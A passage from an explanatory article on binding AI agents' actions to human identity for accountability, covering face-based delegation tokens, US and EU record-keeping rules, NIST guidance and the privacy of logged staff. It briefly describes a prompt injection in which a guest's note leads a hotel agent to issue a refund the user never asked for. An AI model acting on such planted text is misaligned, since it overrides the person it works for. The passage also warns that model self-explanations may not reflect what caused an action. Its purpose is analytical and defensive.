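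The software first encodes the agent's identifier and its permissions as a string of bits and encrypts it. It then adds extra bits that allow later correction of errors, which produces a codeword. A camera takes Dana's picture, and the software turns her features into another string of the same length. It combines the two with XOR, an operation that compares bits in pairs and that a second use of the same string reverses:

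```
sketch             = codeword XOR new face bits
recovered codeword = sketch XOR stored face bits
```

The agent receives a delegation token that contains the sketch and presents it to the identity provider, which has stored Dana's face bits since she enrolled. Two pictures of the same person never produce the same bits, so the recovered codeword contains errors. The code can correct these errors if no more than about 14 percent of the bits are wrong. A stranger's face normally differs by more, so the recovery fails. If the recovery succeeds, the provider logs Dana's name with a fingerprint of the encrypted string, and a separate token service decrypts the string and logs the agent and its permissions.

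BIND's best result was on CFP-FF, a collection of frontal face pictures, where it accepted 96 percent of matching pairs and no mismatched pairs with 1,024 bits for the agent's details. With the same face model and settings, it accepted 93.3 percent of matching pairs and 0.12 percent of mismatched pairs on a second collection, and 89.2 percent of matching pairs on a third. When the space for the agent's details increased to 4,096 bits, acceptance of matching pairs on CFP-FF fell to 84.8 percent.

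At 96 percent, the system would turn Dana away once in 25 attempts. It may also make false matches, although the test found none. The percentages for the frontal pictures rise in steps of 0.2, which suggests about 500 mismatched pairs, and a test of that size could show no errors even if the true error rate were up to about 0.6 percent. The experiments measured face matching on existing pictures and did not test agents at work or attempts to fool the camera.

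The basic design poses a considerable privacy risk because it stores face data at the identity provider without encryption or similar protection. Benjamin and colleagues say that other methods could protect the data, but they leave a rigorous security analysis for later. If the data leaks, Dana can't replace her face the way she could replace a stolen key.

BIND also shows only that she was present when she delegated the task. The agent drafts the permissions, and she could approve them unread. For a hotel refund, a signing key that her phone unlocks by checking her face locally would provide similar evidence without giving the hotel or the identity provider a copy of her face data.

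### What regulated sectors require

A hotel can largely choose how to record its refunds, but hospitals and drug manufacturers have legal record-keeping duties. Most of the relevant rules were written for people using ordinary software, so how they apply to agents is partly open to interpretation.

| Rule | What the text requires | What is unclear for agents |
|---|---|---|
| US health security rule, 45 CFR 164.312 | A unique name or number to identify and track each user, and a way to record and examine activity in systems with electronic health information | Whether an agent counts as a user or only as a tool of one |
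| US drug and medical product records, 21 CFR Part 11 | Secure, time-stamped audit trails, and electronic signatures unique to one individual | Whether an agent's change counts as an entry by the person it works for |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Automatic event logs and effective human oversight for high-risk systems | How much detail about each agent action a log must contain |

The health rule covers hospitals, insurers and companies that handle patient data for them. If a nurse's agent opened patient records through an account shared by the whole ward, the hospital couldn't tell from the account name which nurse was involved. The rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorized access and doesn't mention AI agents. A hospital that logs both the nurse and the agent would be prepared whether or not an agent counts as a user.

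Part 11 is clearer about signatures. Each signature must belong to one individual, so an agent's own signature can't satisfy the rule. The signed record must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. An agent could prepare a test report for a chemist to sign, but using the chemist's signing credentials on its own would defeat the purpose. The audit trail must preserve earlier values, so if an agent changes a measurement, the old one stays visible. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on data integrity, data should be "attributable", meaning that someone can trace each entry to its origin.

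The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Organizations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign oversight to competent people. The general logging rule doesn't require logs to name the person who started each action, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the logs must identify the people who verified the results.

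An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that only refunds bookings probably isn't high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants for the hotel probably is.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is developing guidance that could settle some practical questions, though it wouldn't change these laws. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked how agents could log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to tie each action to a human's authorization. Logging intent is difficult because a model's explanation of an action, such as the one Crane received at PocketOS, may not reflect what produced the action. A log should label such explanations as model output.

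Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Back to the Future*, the first post in a series based partly on those comments, concludes that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them. NIST names financial transactions and health information sharing as areas that need non-repudiation. The series continued on October 27 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

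NIST (2026) also finalized its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse on September 15. Its guidance for agents is less advanced. NCCoE, NIST's applied cybersecurity center, is still asking for feedback on its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the project page's term for AI). The page lists a summary of the comments and a resource hub. NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with working examples. The concept paper limits the first stage to agents inside organizations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources, so it would cover Dana's agent but not one that a guest brings.

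### When Dana's name is in the log

Suppose Dana asks the agent only to look up booking 4471, but a guest's note leads it to issue a refund as well. If her task grant was too broad, the refund call would pass. The log would correctly list her as the subject, but she neither requested nor knew about the refund.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the system and those who built it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where attention focused on operators who had only limited control over the automation.

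Identity binding could make this worse because it places one person's name beside every action. A manager who sees `subject=dana` may conclude that Dana is to blame. Requiring Dana's approval may only record her consent without giving her much control.

One reply is that someone must be answerable, and the agent can't be. Lin and colleagues argue that agents have no legal standing and that the law of agency attributes their actions to the people or organizations they act for. They conclude that binding each agent to a liable party is the only workable approach for now. That party could be the hotel rather than Dana, since the hotel employs her, decided to use the agent and gave her refund rights. Elish's criticism applies more strongly to Beyer's (2026) *Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, which traces every agent to a human who "ultimately bears responsibility"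 for its actions.

A better reply is to record everyone who shaped the result. The entry could list the hotel as Dana's employer, the booking company as the agent's operator, and the model's vendor. It could also record where each argument in the call came from and which version of the access rules applied, which would show what each party contributed. An investigator could then see that the refund request came from the guest's note, not Dana's message, and that the booking company's rules allowed the call anyway. That evidence points to the guest and the company rather than to Dana.

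When a record names more parties, each can also blame another. The hotel and the booking company should therefore agree in their contract who investigates and who pays when injected text causes a refund, because the log can only supply facts for that decision.

In more complex systems, the facts may not show clearly who is responsible. Shah and Kathrotia cite a mathematical analysis of teams made up of people and agents. In that analysis, once a team's combined autonomy passes a threshold and its members' actions influence one another in a loop, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements of accountability at once. Audits can't fix this unless the team also limits its autonomy. The result applies to a model of such teams, and Dana's refund is far simpler, but it is a reason not to expect better logs to resolve every dispute.

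### The privacy of the person in the log

The entries that clear Dana also show when she wrote to the agent, what she asked, how long she took to approve a refund and which guests she dealt with. Her employer could use them to monitor her, and anyone who stole them could learn a great deal about the hotel's guests.

Some of this detail doesn't need to be in the main log. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, which look like random codes to anyone without the key, and keeping full messages in a separate encrypted or restricted store. Limits on how long messages are kept are harder to apply when an agent has long-term memory. If the agent saves something from Dana's conversation, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the original messages for as long as the memory exists, so that an investigator can trace the memory to its source. A hotel that deletes chats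 after ninety days would have to delete the related memories too, or keep those chats longer.

Tracing actions across companies also creates a privacy risk. If the hotel, the bank and an airline all used the same identifier for Dana, they could combine their records of her. Beyer avoids identifiers that work everywhere, but warns that companies could still link a person's activities by reusing an identifier or revealing too much of a delegation chain. Lin and colleagues would instead register the link between a user and an agent on a blockchain, where anyone could look it up. Their design verifies people without publishing their personal details, but a permanent public record could still reveal patterns, especially if someone later discovered who was behind an identifier.

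Another option is to divide the information. Shah and Kathrotia describe a national system for identifying agents in China that splits the link between an agent and its legally responsible owner across two public agencies, so identifying the owner requires a separate legal order to each. BIND's two logs similarly separate the user from the agent's task, but the paper presents this as a way to trace actions, not to protect privacy.

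The booking company could do something similar by logging Dana under a code that only the hotel can match to her name. This would limit what the booking company or a thief learns, but it wouldn't protect her from the hotel, her employer, which would hold both the code and the name. The hotel would need its own rule. For example, a manager could look up the name behind a disputed refund only together with a staff representative, and could not use the log to measure how quickly clerks work.
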